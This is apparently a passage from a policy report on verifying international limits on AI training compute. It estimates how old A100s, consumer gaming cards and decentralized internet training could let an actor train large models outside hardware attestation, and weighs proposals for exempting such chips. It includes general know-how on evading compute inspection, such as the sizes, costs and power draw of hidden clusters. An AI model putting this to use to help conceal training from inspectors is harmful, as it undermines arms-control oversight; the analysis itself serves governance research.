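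Old chips could be similarly useful in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores its attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts, called rollouts, is mostly inference. Old chips could do this in one building and send the results to newer chips in another, which would adjust the weights. The old chips would occasionally need fresh copies of the weights, but this takes far less communication than sharing every step of the training calculation. Because of the delay between copies, some rollouts come from a slightly outdated model, so the developer has to limit the delay or correct for it.

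Old chips can also do fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight per token, so fine-tuning the 30-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens would take 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One server with eight A100s at 35% utilisation could do that in less than six hours. The server would have enough memory, but not much more than the job needs.

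The same server could run small experiments. In 100 days, it could perform about 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than either estimate of what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 (2.3 × 10²¹ from Construction Physics and 5 × 10²¹ from Internazionale). A developer with 500 such servers could test 500 ideas at once, one per server, without a fast network between them.

This kind of research takes up a large part of AI developers' computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D) in 2025. In 2024, most of its R&D computing power went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, on why developers experiment before a large run: "You want to be sure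 that you've algorithmically got the right thing."

### Why the share of FLOP can understate a contribution

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP on attested chips. If A100s secretly did 1% of the ordinary training calculations, the attested chips could have done that work instead by running about 1% longer. Share of FLOP is then a reasonable measure of how much the A100s contributed.

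It's a poor measure if the A100s wrote some of the training data. The thousand A100s in the earlier example would write 4.7 trillion tokens using about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 0.03% of the compute used in the final run. If those tokens taught the model a skill it couldn't have learned from the developer's other data, running the attested chips 0.03% longer on that other data would not make up for losing the tokens.

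Experiments can have an even larger effect, because a developer can apply what it learns to the whole run. If a 10²³ FLOP experiment leads to a method that cuts the computation needed for a given result by 10%, it saves 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times what the experiment used, on a run that would otherwise take 10²⁷. Most experiments don't produce anything so useful, and some methods that work on small models fail on large ones. This is one reason to run many experiments and repeat the promising ones at larger sizes.

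Grok 4 fits the general point that a model's abilities depend on training methods as well as total FLOP. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked improved training methods that other companies had found. This is speculation, and the models differ in many other ways.

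Signed measurements of computation would not reveal this kind of help, because an attested H100 performs the same number of FLOP on a page of text whether a person wrote it or an A100 generated it.

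## Consumer graphics cards

NVIDIA stopped selling A100s years ago, so the number in service can only fall. But it still sells tens of millions of gaming cards a year, and it lists no supported way for any of them to attest. The first premise of the sunset argument, that unattested chips stop shipping, is therefore false for gaming cards. Epoch AI leaves these cards out of its chip counts, so they are missing from the world totals used so far.

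### How many there are

NVIDIA does not publish sales of individual gaming models, but analysts count shipments of graphics cards of all kinds. Peddie reports 12.5 million shipped in the second quarter of 2026 in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*. That is close to the 12.7 million that Jon Peddie Research counted in the third quarter of 2021, according to a release reposted on TechPowerUp. NVIDIA's share of these shipments rose from 84% in late 2024 to 94% a year later, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Now Controls Over 90% Of PC Graphics Card Market*.

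The market shrank for part of the period between those two quarters, so suppose shipments averaged 10 million cards a quarter from late 2020 to late 2026 and NVIDIA made 85% of them. NVIDIA would then have sold about 200 million cards over those six years.

Most of those are modest cards that few AI developers would want. The top models of the last three generations, the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090, matter most. The table converts them to H100e, assuming the peak 8-bit speeds shown and 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100.

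| Card | Launch | Operations per second (8-bit) | H100e | Speed in 16-bit training, relative to an H100 | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | 284 trillion | 0.14 | 0.07 | 24 GB |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 661 trillion | 0.33 | 0.17 | 24 GB |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 838 trillion | 0.42 | 0.21 | 32 GB |

The cards do worse in 16-bit training because they run at half speed when adding up results at the higher precision that training normally needs.

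The weakest part of the estimate is the fraction of NVIDIA's 200 million cards that are high-end. The next table gives the result for three values of that fraction. It assumes equal numbers of the three models, which gives an average of 0.30 H100e per card, and it ignores cards that have failed.

| Assumed high-end fraction | High-end cards | Computing power | Share of world total, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
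| 1% | 2 million | 0.6 million H100e | 2% |
| 2.5% | 5 million | 1.5 million H100e | 5% |
| 5% | 10 million | 3 million H100e | 9% |

NVIDIA's revenue provides a rough check. Its gaming revenue rose 41%, from about $11.3 billion to $16.0 billion, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). If gaming revenue averaged $12 billion over the six years, the total was $72 billion. NVIDIA sells mostly to companies that build the finished cards, so it might receive $1,200 for each high-end one. At that price, ten million high-end cards would account for a sixth of its gaming revenue, which is believable. Twenty million would account for a third, which seems too much for cards that most gamers can't afford.

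Even the low estimate is nearly twice the computing power of all the A100s and A800s that NVIDIA sold in 2022 and 2023. If a typical card among the other 195 million is a third as fast as an RTX 3090, together they provide about 9 million H100e, almost a third of the computing power of the world's dedicated AI chips.

The stock of high-end cards is also still growing. If 2.5% of the roughly 45 million cards that NVIDIA now sells each year are RTX 5090s, they add about 0.5 million H100e a year, or 2.4% of all new computing power. If that percentage held steady, these cards alone would keep the unattested share of computing power from reaching zero, because that share tends towards the unattested fraction of new chips. The percentage will probably fall, because sales of data-centre chips are growing much faster. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, NVIDIA's revenue was $107.6 billion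 from data centres and $8.2 billion from everything else, including gaming, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Gaming cards will therefore probably make up a shrinking share of all computing power, even as the amount they provide keeps rising.

### Why a pile of cards is not a cluster

Someone who wants to train a large model on gaming cards can either buy thousands of them and put them in one building or persuade thousands of owners to contribute theirs over the internet.

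In one building, the first difficulty is memory. At 16 bytes per weight, the usual requirement for training, a 24-gigabyte card can hold a model with at most 1.5 billion weights. Anything larger has to be split across several cards, which then exchange data constantly. The RTX 4090 and 5090 have no NVLink, so they use the computer's ordinary expansion slots. Compared with the links between H100s, these are about 14 times slower for the 4090 and 7 times slower for the 5090. (The 3090 can be linked to one other card.)

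Consumer cards also need more power for the same amount of computing. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, about half as much as a B200, but has only a sixth of the B200's computing power. NVIDIA's driver licence also forbids the use of many consumer cards in data centres. This gives cloud companies a good reason to avoid them, but it is unlikely to deter a government that is already breaking an arms-control agreement.

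A large cluster is still possible despite these problems. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that the practical problems are "likely manageable, given a substantial engineering effort". It estimates that high-end consumer cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offer three to six times more theoretical performance per dollar. It also cites news reports of Chinese workshops that refit gaming cards for AI work, for example by upgrading their memory.

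If slow connections held utilisation to 20%, a training run of GPT-4's size would take 100 days on about 58,000 RTX 5090s. At $2,000 each, the cards would cost $116 million. They would draw 33 megawatts, and the whole site perhaps twice that. An A100 cluster could do the same work with about a quarter of the power, but a government or a large company could still afford the gaming cards.

Cards in people's homes have a much worse problem. In ordinary training, each chip computes a gradient, which is a list of how every weight should change so that the model better fits that chip's portion of the data. The chips then combine their gradients and update the model before moving on. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips communicate several times a second.

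For a model with 10 billion weights, a gradient stored in 16-bit numbers takes up 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second. Sending one gradient would therefore take:

160,000 megabits ÷ 60 megabits per second ≈ 2,670 seconds, or 44 minutes

A 400-gigabit data-centre link could send the data for one update in 0.4 seconds. If the developer trains on a trillion tokens and updates the model after every 4 million, training takes 250,000 updates. The uploads alone would take 28 hours over the data-centre link and 21 years over a home connection.

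### Training with less communication

A method called DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets around much of this by having the participants communicate less often. As Epoch AI describes it, each participant, or node, has its own copy of the model, and training goes in rounds:

1. Every node starts the round with an identical copy of the weights.
2. Each node trains its copy on its own data for many steps, called inner steps, without contacting the others.
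3. Each node works out how far its weights have moved since the start of the round.
4. The nodes exchange these differences and combine them into a single update to the shared model. This is the outer step.
5. Every node takes the updated weights and starts the next round.

With 500 inner steps per round, the nodes communicate once every 500 steps instead of after every step. The copies of the model drift apart during a round, so the method isn't mathematically equivalent to ordinary training, but Douillard and colleagues found only a small loss of quality at 500 steps.

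The nodes can also send less data each time by rounding the numbers to 8 or 4 bits (quantization) or sending only the largest changes (sparsification). To limit the resulting error, a node can keep track of what it left out and add it to a later message. A refinement called Streaming DiLoCo sends different parts of the model at different times while training continues, so the processors spend less time waiting.

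Applying the first two ideas to the 10-billion-weight example, and counting only uploads, gives the following:

| Method and connection | Time per upload | Number of uploads | Total upload time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, data-centre link | 0.4 seconds | 250,000 | 28 hours |
| Ordinary training, home connection | 44 minutes | 250,000 | 21 years |
| 100 inner steps, 8-bit numbers, home connection | 22 minutes | 2,500 | 39 days |
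| 500 inner steps, 4-bit numbers, home connection | 11 minutes | 500 | 4 days |

Limited bandwidth used to be a prohibitive problem and is now a tolerable one, but DiLoCo gets less efficient as more nodes join. According to results that Epoch AI cites, going from one node to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run on 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much computation as a centralised one, though this estimate extrapolates far beyond the tested range.

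DiLoCo also doesn't reduce the memory each node needs. Each node must hold the whole model, which at 16 bytes per weight takes 160 gigabytes for 10 billion weights. A gaming PC with one card has far less than that, but a server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s has more than enough, so DiLoCo is probably more useful to someone with A100 servers in several buildings than to a group of gamers. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind and Meta have researched these techniques partly because they can help make older hardware useful again.

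Gaming cards need a different approach, in which each card holds only a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the card that holds the next few. Each card spends a smaller fraction of its time on communication when the layers are wider, because doubling the width of every layer doubles the data the card has to send but quadruples the calculation it has to do. Pluralis, a company that develops this kind of training, has compressed the data passed between layers by a factor of up to 100.

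### The largest runs over the internet

Few of these runs have been large, and most of the best-known ones seem to have needed more than a gaming PC. The table is current to the end of 2025. Its last column is inferred from each run's training method and memory requirements.

| Run | Developer | Weights | Training compute | Hardware each participant needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Multi-GPU server |
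| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | Up to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP | Probably a multi-GPU server |
| Covenant72B (unfinished) | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP per trillion tokens | Multi-GPU server |
| Protocol Model | Pluralis | 8 billion | Up to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP | A consumer card could be enough |
| Volunteer run | Pluralis | 7.5 billion | Not given | A consumer card could be enough |

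INTELLECT-1 used two of the techniques described above, 100 inner steps and 8-bit numbers. Its nodes trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing. A 60-megabit home line would have needed 22 minutes just to upload the data, so the participants evidently had faster connections than most households.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest of these runs used about a thousandth as much computation as Grok 4. It expects the gap to narrow, because the largest internet runs have grown about 20× a year since 2020, compared with 5× a year for the largest runs overall. If both rates held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

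Bandwidth probably won't prevent large-scale decentralized training. Epoch AI calculates that 4-bit numbers and sparsification would allow a model eight times as large as INTELLECT-1, which would normally require 64 times as much training compute, and that Streaming DiLoCo could allow another fourfold increase in compute. Together, these would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, not far below GPT-4. Nobody has yet shown that all the techniques work together at that scale, and such a model would need servers with far more memory.

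Finding enough participants looks harder. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins for medical research, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that speed, a network could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly as much as GPT-4's training run. But Folding@home's volunteers could work on separate pieces of the problem. If the sixfold penalty for having 10,000 nodes applied to a training network of that size, the run would be equivalent to only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of ordinary training.

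Paying people could attract more hardware, as it has for Bitcoin's decentralised network. Epoch AI values Bitcoin's equipment at about $30 billion, enough to build an AI data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But miners earn coins they can sell, and it isn't clear that contributors to a shared AI model would earn anything comparable. Epoch AI concludes that internet training is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

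*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats training across several large data centres separately from volunteer projects that use consumer graphics cards. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites. An inspector would be much more likely to find those sites than graphics cards in thousands of spare bedrooms.

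The other is reinforcement learning, which demands much less of home connections. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to generate attempts at problems and improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. The nodes generating attempts used four times as much computing power as the ones adjusting the weights. Generating attempts takes far less memory than training. At 4 bits per weight, a 32-billion-weight model takes 16 gigabytes, so it fits on an RTX 3090. Gaming PCs could therefore help with this stage of a model's development even if they do none of the original training.

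### The case for exempting them

Aarne and Petrie argue that an international agreement could probably exempt consumer GPUs, provided governments made reasonable efforts to limit the cards' usefulness in large clusters and to stop anyone from stockpiling them. Their main premises are that intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors would notice if a state or large company used gaming cards on a large scale, that there are probably too few cards for such an effort anyway, and that recalling cards already sold would be impractical if they turned out to be dangerous.

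The first premise depends on the size of the purchase. A training run of GPT-4's size would need 58,000 RTX 5090s, about 5% of a year's supply on the middle estimate of sales. A buyer who spread the order over two years and several front companies might well escape notice, at least until the cluster started to draw tens of megawatts. A model like GPT-6 Astra, at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, would need about 2.8 million cards running for 100 days. That many cards is roughly two and a half years of worldwide supply, and probably no one could buy them unnoticed. IAPS likewise considers massive legal imports by China implausible, because they would probably lead the US to tighten its export controls.

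Aarne and Petrie suggest that officials could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers. This would help with new cards but much less with second-hand ones, which are resold without a distributor.

The second premise is weaker. Aarne and Petrie cite the IAPS report for it, but the report only partly supports it. IAPS estimates that a well-resourced buyer could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of consumer GPUs over ten years, which would not be enough to keep up with the frontier but would be enough "to quickly replicate OpenAI's GPT-4". Better enforcement could cut the number of cards to about a third, which would still leave a large cluster. The stock estimates above are consistent with this, since 58,000 cards are little more than 1% of the middle estimate of 5 million. The stock is therefore too small to overtake the largest developers,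 but far more than enough to exceed a fixed limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Aarne and Petrie can accept much of this, because they want to govern the frontier as it moves. They acknowledge that malicious actors could fine-tune and run models on consumer cards, but think such actors would be unlikely to get the weights of powerful models if hardware protections secured them. Those protections don't help when developers publish the weights, as with GLM 5.3, which built the Firefox attacks.

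Recalling existing cards would certainly be impractical. Peddie forecasts that 193 million graphics cards will be in use by 2030, and no government has a list of who owns them. Exempting existing cards may therefore be unavoidable, but this doesn't show whether an exemption is safe.

It is also a poor reason to leave new cards alone. Aarne and Petrie argue that restricting new sales would do little to hamper malicious actors who can already get old cards. But on the middle estimates, NVIDIA adds about 0.5 million H100e of high-end cards a year to the 1.5 million already in people's homes, so three years of sales would match the existing stock, with faster cards that have more memory. Aarne and Petrie mention a mild alternative, a small tax on features such as fast networking, which large clusters need but gamers rarely do.

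Aarne and Petrie also claim that training very powerful models across large numbers of home computers is "unlikely to ever be feasible", where "very powerful" means relative to the best models of the time. Epoch AI's analysis supports them for this decade, because it finds that the main constraint is a shortage of willing participants rather than bandwidth. "Ever" is harder to defend, because the largest training runs over the internet have been growing four times as fast as the largest runs overall. Even if the claim is right, a network of volunteers could still train a model as capable as GPT-4 once the best models are far more capable.

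Exempting gaming cards from an agreement therefore means tolerating whatever people can train on them. A secret cluster in one building could already carry out a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP or more. An inspector worried about such a cluster should probably look for the building, because 58,000 gaming cards give off 33 megawatts of heat.

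## Falling compute needs and the moving frontier

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP produces a better model each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. They improve model designs, choose better training data and use existing models to help train new ones. Old chips may therefore be able to build more capable models every year even as their numbers fall, which is the most serious objection to the capability version of the sunset argument.

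### How a shrinking stock can do more

Suppose that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *a* each year. If *a* = 3, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP this year will take 3 × 10²⁴ next year. For the owner of an old cluster, this is as good as having every chip triple in speed. If a fraction *r* of the chips also leaves service each year, the cluster's reach (the most demanding model it can build) changes each year by a factor of:

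*a* × (1 − *r*)

With *a* = 3 and 10% attrition, a reasonable working value for A100s, reach grows 2.7× a year. It shrinks only if *a* is below 1 / (1 − *r*), which is 1.11 at 10% attrition. Even if chips lasted only three years on average, an *a* of 1.4 would keep reach from shrinking.

Suppose a developer has 340,000 H100e, and 10,600 A100s make up 1% of that. Those A100s can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The developer's total computing power grows 2.6× a year, all the new chips attest, and 10% of the A100s leave service each year.

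| Year | A100s left | Share of the developer's computing power | FLOP the A100s perform in 100 days | FLOP needed for the same model with year-0 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,600 | 1.0% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 9,500 | 0.35% | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 8,600 | 0.12% | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 7,700 | 0.04% | 7.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |

In three years, the A100s' share of computing power falls by a factor of 24, but falling compute needs let them do work that would have taken 20 times as much compute at the start. In this case, the sunset argument works well for the A100s' share of computing power but fails for their capability.

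### Estimates of the yearly gain

The size of this effect depends on *a*, and published estimates run from about 3 to about 60.

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in pre-training, the main stage of training, fell about 3× a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter post whose author worked on some of these estimates, gives a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64× on updated data. The author also concedes that the method assumes all developers have equally good techniques at any one time, which is clearly false, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

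Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that:

capability = *k* × log(training FLOP) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability extra computation adds, and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b* / *k*). Their central values, 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, give about 6× a year. But *k* was estimated from only 12 models, and because it is in the exponent, small differences in it change the result a great deal. The Llama 2 family gives 4× and the Llama 3.1 family 20×, and the full range is 1× to 50×.

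The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. For MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher found the least computation any model had used to reach each of several capability levels. He measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×.

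Results for individual levels ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year, so neither summary figure is precise. One commenter on Scher's full post objected that two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16× and an average of 44×, after which the commenter withdrew the objection. Scher's overall estimate is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

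These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues looked only at pre-training. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly developers find ways to reach an existing capability with less compute. A developer who is catching up can train on a stronger model's output, a technique called distillation, and the stronger model's training compute is not counted. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models.

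Scher's figure probably overstates progress in some respects. Many recent models do better because they use more compute for each answer, which moves some of the compute from training to running the model. Developers may also tune newer models to do well on the benchmarks.

Catch-up is still the more relevant measure for someone who wants to copy an existing capability on old A100s, since that person would presumably use any stronger model available. In one of Scher's comparisons, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a Chinese model, outperformed a model its developer had released seven and a half months earlier, despite using about a tenth of the training compute. Training the newer model took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which about 830 A100s could perform in 100 days.

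Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability, but it doesn't by itself take a developer beyond the best existing model. A rate of 60× a year therefore can't continue for long on an old cluster, because a developer using it would soon reach the frontier and have no better model to distill.

Epoch AI's post gives a guess of about 10× for the overall rate, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three lower estimates of 3× to 4×. But one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another comes from the prices of running models, so their agreement may be partly a coincidence. A value of 3 seems a cautious choice for an inspector's calculations, though perhaps not cautious enough for capabilities that developers can easily distil.

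### Whether old clusters get the full gain

A better training method usually needs fewer operations on any chip. Older chips benefit too, unless the method relies on a feature they lack, such as 8-bit floating-point numbers, which an A100 cannot use. The size of the training run may matter more than the age of the chips.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with older and newer methods. The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with Transformers, the design behind today's language models. The advantage of Transformers grew with the size of the training run. They needed 7.9 times less computation than LSTMs to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

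From these experiments and earlier research, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods improved less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023 for very small runs, but 3,360-fold for runs of about 10²² FLOP, which were typical of notable models in 2023. These gains average no more than 1.5× a year for the very small runs and about 2.1× a year for the larger ones. They conclude that better algorithms have helped developers with a lot of computing power more than developers with little.

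If they are right, *a* is lower for anyone who cannot keep scaling up. Some of what looks like steady invention would be a few old ideas producing larger gains as training runs grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. Models trained on an old cluster would then stop improving once the cluster had too little compute for newer algorithms.

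The evidence for this is only suggestive. Gundlach and colleagues' models had at most 29 million weights, and Epoch AI notes in a post that the results extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also looked for changes in how performance scales with size, and found that their contribution was negligible.

A cluster of 10,600 A100s is not small in this sense either. Its 10²⁵ FLOP is hundreds of times the 2023 level in the study, so it could benefit from every method that already works at that size. It would not benefit from future methods that help only in runs of, say, 10²⁷ FLOP. This probably lowers *a* for old clusters, but their reach would keep growing unless *a* fell to 1.11.

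### The moving-frontier reply

Aarne and Petrie answer this objection with their case for governing the moving frontier. They accept that compute needs will fall, but point out that the advances that help small developers typically make the largest training runs more efficient too. The leaders will therefore very likely stay ahead, and the countermeasures they develop reduce the danger from a model of any given ability. On this view, governments don't need to defend a fixed limit on capabilities forever.

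The arithmetic supports their claim about the lead. If the largest training run grows by a factor of *i* each year and everyone has the same methods, the frontier's reach grows by *a* × *i* and the old cluster's by *a* × (1 − *r*). The *a* cancels, so the ratio between them grows by *i* / (1 − *r*). With 2.5× annual growth in the largest run and 10% annual attrition, a frontier developer that starts with 100 times the old cluster's reach has about 2,100 times as much three years later. If algorithmic progress helps large runs more than small ones, the gap widens faster.

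Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the same process as two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders improve as well. They usually discover new capabilities first, and everyone else gets them later.

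Pilz and colleagues add that leading developers have extended their lead by raising their spending faster than others and keeping their best methods secret. But their conclusion is more guarded than Aarne and Petrie's. They think overseeing the largest developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", though dangerous capabilities eventually spread.

The growth formula gives an estimate of how long that takes. Suppose a frontier developer reaches a dangerous capability today with 10²⁷ FLOP, 100 times what the 10,600 A100s can perform in 100 days. The A100s catch up after ln(100) / ln(*a*(1 − *r*)) years.

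| Yearly gain, *a* | Where the figure comes from | Growth of the A100s' reach | Time until they catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, very small runs | 1.35× a year | 15 years |
| 2.1× | Gundlach and colleagues, 2023-sized runs | 1.9× a year | 7 years |
| 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7× a year | 4.6 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 5.4× a year | 2.7 years |
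| 16× | MIRI, median | 14× a year | 1.7 years |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 54× a year | 1.2 years |

Aarne and Petrie's reply is much more comforting if defenders have seven years to prepare than if they have less than two. The capability at stake also matters.

### When a lead is not enough

A large lead in computing power can turn into a small lead in practice. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare developers whose spending on training grows exponentially with developers on a fixed budget. They prove that if a measure of performance has an upper limit, the gap between the two eventually shrinks to nothing, however much faster the leader's compute grows. The success rate on a fixed task is such a measure, because it cannot exceed 100%. The length of the longest task a model can complete has no such limit, so on that measure the leader can stay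 ahead indefinitely. (Their fixed-budget developer also benefits from cheaper new chips. The owner of an old cluster does not, so would catch up more slowly.)

Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate on a fixed task takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. If a frontier model fails 5% of the time, a model trained with a ninetieth of the compute would fail about 10% of the time. That difference would hardly matter to an attacker who can try again.

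The frontier developer's lead then helps only if defenders can use it for protection, which may be possible in cybersecurity. Pilz and colleagues suggest that advanced models could find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, and that once everyone has installed the fix, finding the same flaw with a weaker model gives an attacker no advantage.

Biological threats may be much harder to defend against. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Such models can also take little compute to train. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, which one A100 could perform in 11 days. If a model of that size were dangerous, a better model elsewhere might not help, and no plausible attrition of older GPUs would prevent someone from training it.

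Even where a good defence is possible, someone has to build and deploy it. Pilz and colleagues note that companies may not do this unless governments pay them. Some defences also need legal permission, for example to act inside sensitive computer networks or to monitor private messages for signs of manipulation. If that takes three years, the defence arrives in time at *a* = 3 but too late at *a* = 6.

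The reply is also weaker if the most advanced models are hard to control, because defenders could not safely rely on them. A responsible developer might recognise the problem and keep such a model switched off, but the ability to build one would still spread.

Aarne and Petrie also assume that the frontier keeps moving, but an international agreement might stop that movement. If governments halted large training runs because models had become too dangerous, the leading developers would no longer be building stronger systems for defence. Anyone with hidden A100s could keep improving their methods and get closer to the banned capability. Pilz and colleagues likewise argue that a voluntary pause becomes less effective the longer it lasts. However, Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on computing power could slow algorithmic progress, partly because researchers often cannot tell which methods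 work at scale without large runs. A halt might therefore lower *a* and give governments more time than the table shows.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

A legal threshold can stay fixed, as the EU's does at 10²⁵ FLOP. It could instead fall as methods improve, so that it always covers the same capability, or rise with the largest training runs. The table shows how many A100s it would take to reach each kind of threshold in 100 days. The rising threshold is 10% of the largest run, which starts at 10²⁷ FLOP and grows 2.5× a year.

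| Year | Fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP | Fixed capability (*a* = 3) | 10% of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,600 | 10,600 | 106,000 |
| 1 | 10,600 | 3,500 | 266,000 |
| 2 | 10,600 | 1,200 | 665,000 |
| 3 | 10,600 | 390 | 1.7 million |

Inspectors who only have to enforce the EU's number can ignore algorithmic progress, because the threshold counts FLOP regardless of the developer's methods. Attrition helps them a little, since after three years at 10% annual attrition, a cluster that started with 10,600 A100s would need 137 days to reach the threshold instead of 100. But algorithmic progress would make the threshold catch less of what it was meant to catch. At *a* = 3, a run just below the threshold in year three would produce as good a model as a 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in year zero.

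*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses limits on the size of pre-training runs as a stand-in for limits on dangerous development, and lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification.

A threshold tied to a fixed capability avoids the problem, but inspectors would soon have to find very small clusters. By year three, 390 A100s would be enough to cross it. If *a* were 6, 49 would be enough, and they would fit in seven ordinary servers. Most A100s are missing from public records, so inspectors would have little hope of ruling out a cluster of that size. The capability version of the sunset argument therefore fails here even if most of the old chips are gone.

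The sunset argument works best with a threshold that rises with the frontier. By year three, the threshold would be 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and all the A100s and A800s that NVIDIA sold in 2022 and 2023, running together for 100 days, could not reach it. But developers could train much stronger models without crossing it. The threshold would be above the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and with training methods 27 times as efficient, a run just below it would match one of about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP today. Allowing this is acceptable only if defences have improved as much as Aarne and Petrie hope.

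To avoid relying on this hope alone, they propose that an international body track what people can do with clusters that lack hardware guarantees. The body could lower the size limit for these clusters if the models trained on them proved more dangerous than expected, and raise it if defences worked well. Governments would have to keep renegotiating these limits, because no technical mechanism could force a country that makes its own chips to accept a stricter one.

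## Rules and claims that cover the unattested remainder

Governments have several ways to deal with chips that cannot attest, but most of them depend on finding the chips first. For example, a size limit on unattested clusters is only useful if inspectors know where those clusters are.

The table compares six options. The times for the first four come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want an agreement, so those four options would probably take longer in ordinary politics. The last two times are rough estimates.

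| Option | What it needs | What it leaves uncovered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff date | A law, and new chips that attest securely | Every chip sold earlier | 2–5 years until secure chips dominate the stock |
| Census | Records from makers and owners | Chips with false or missing records | Under 1 year for a registry |
| Inspection | Access to data centres | Undeclared sites | Under 1 year to count chips, under 2 for constant monitoring |
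| Retrofit | A secure device and access to each server | Chips nobody finds | 1–3 years |
| Buy-back | Money, replacement chips and a place to destroy the old ones | Owners who don't want to sell | Months to start, years to finish |
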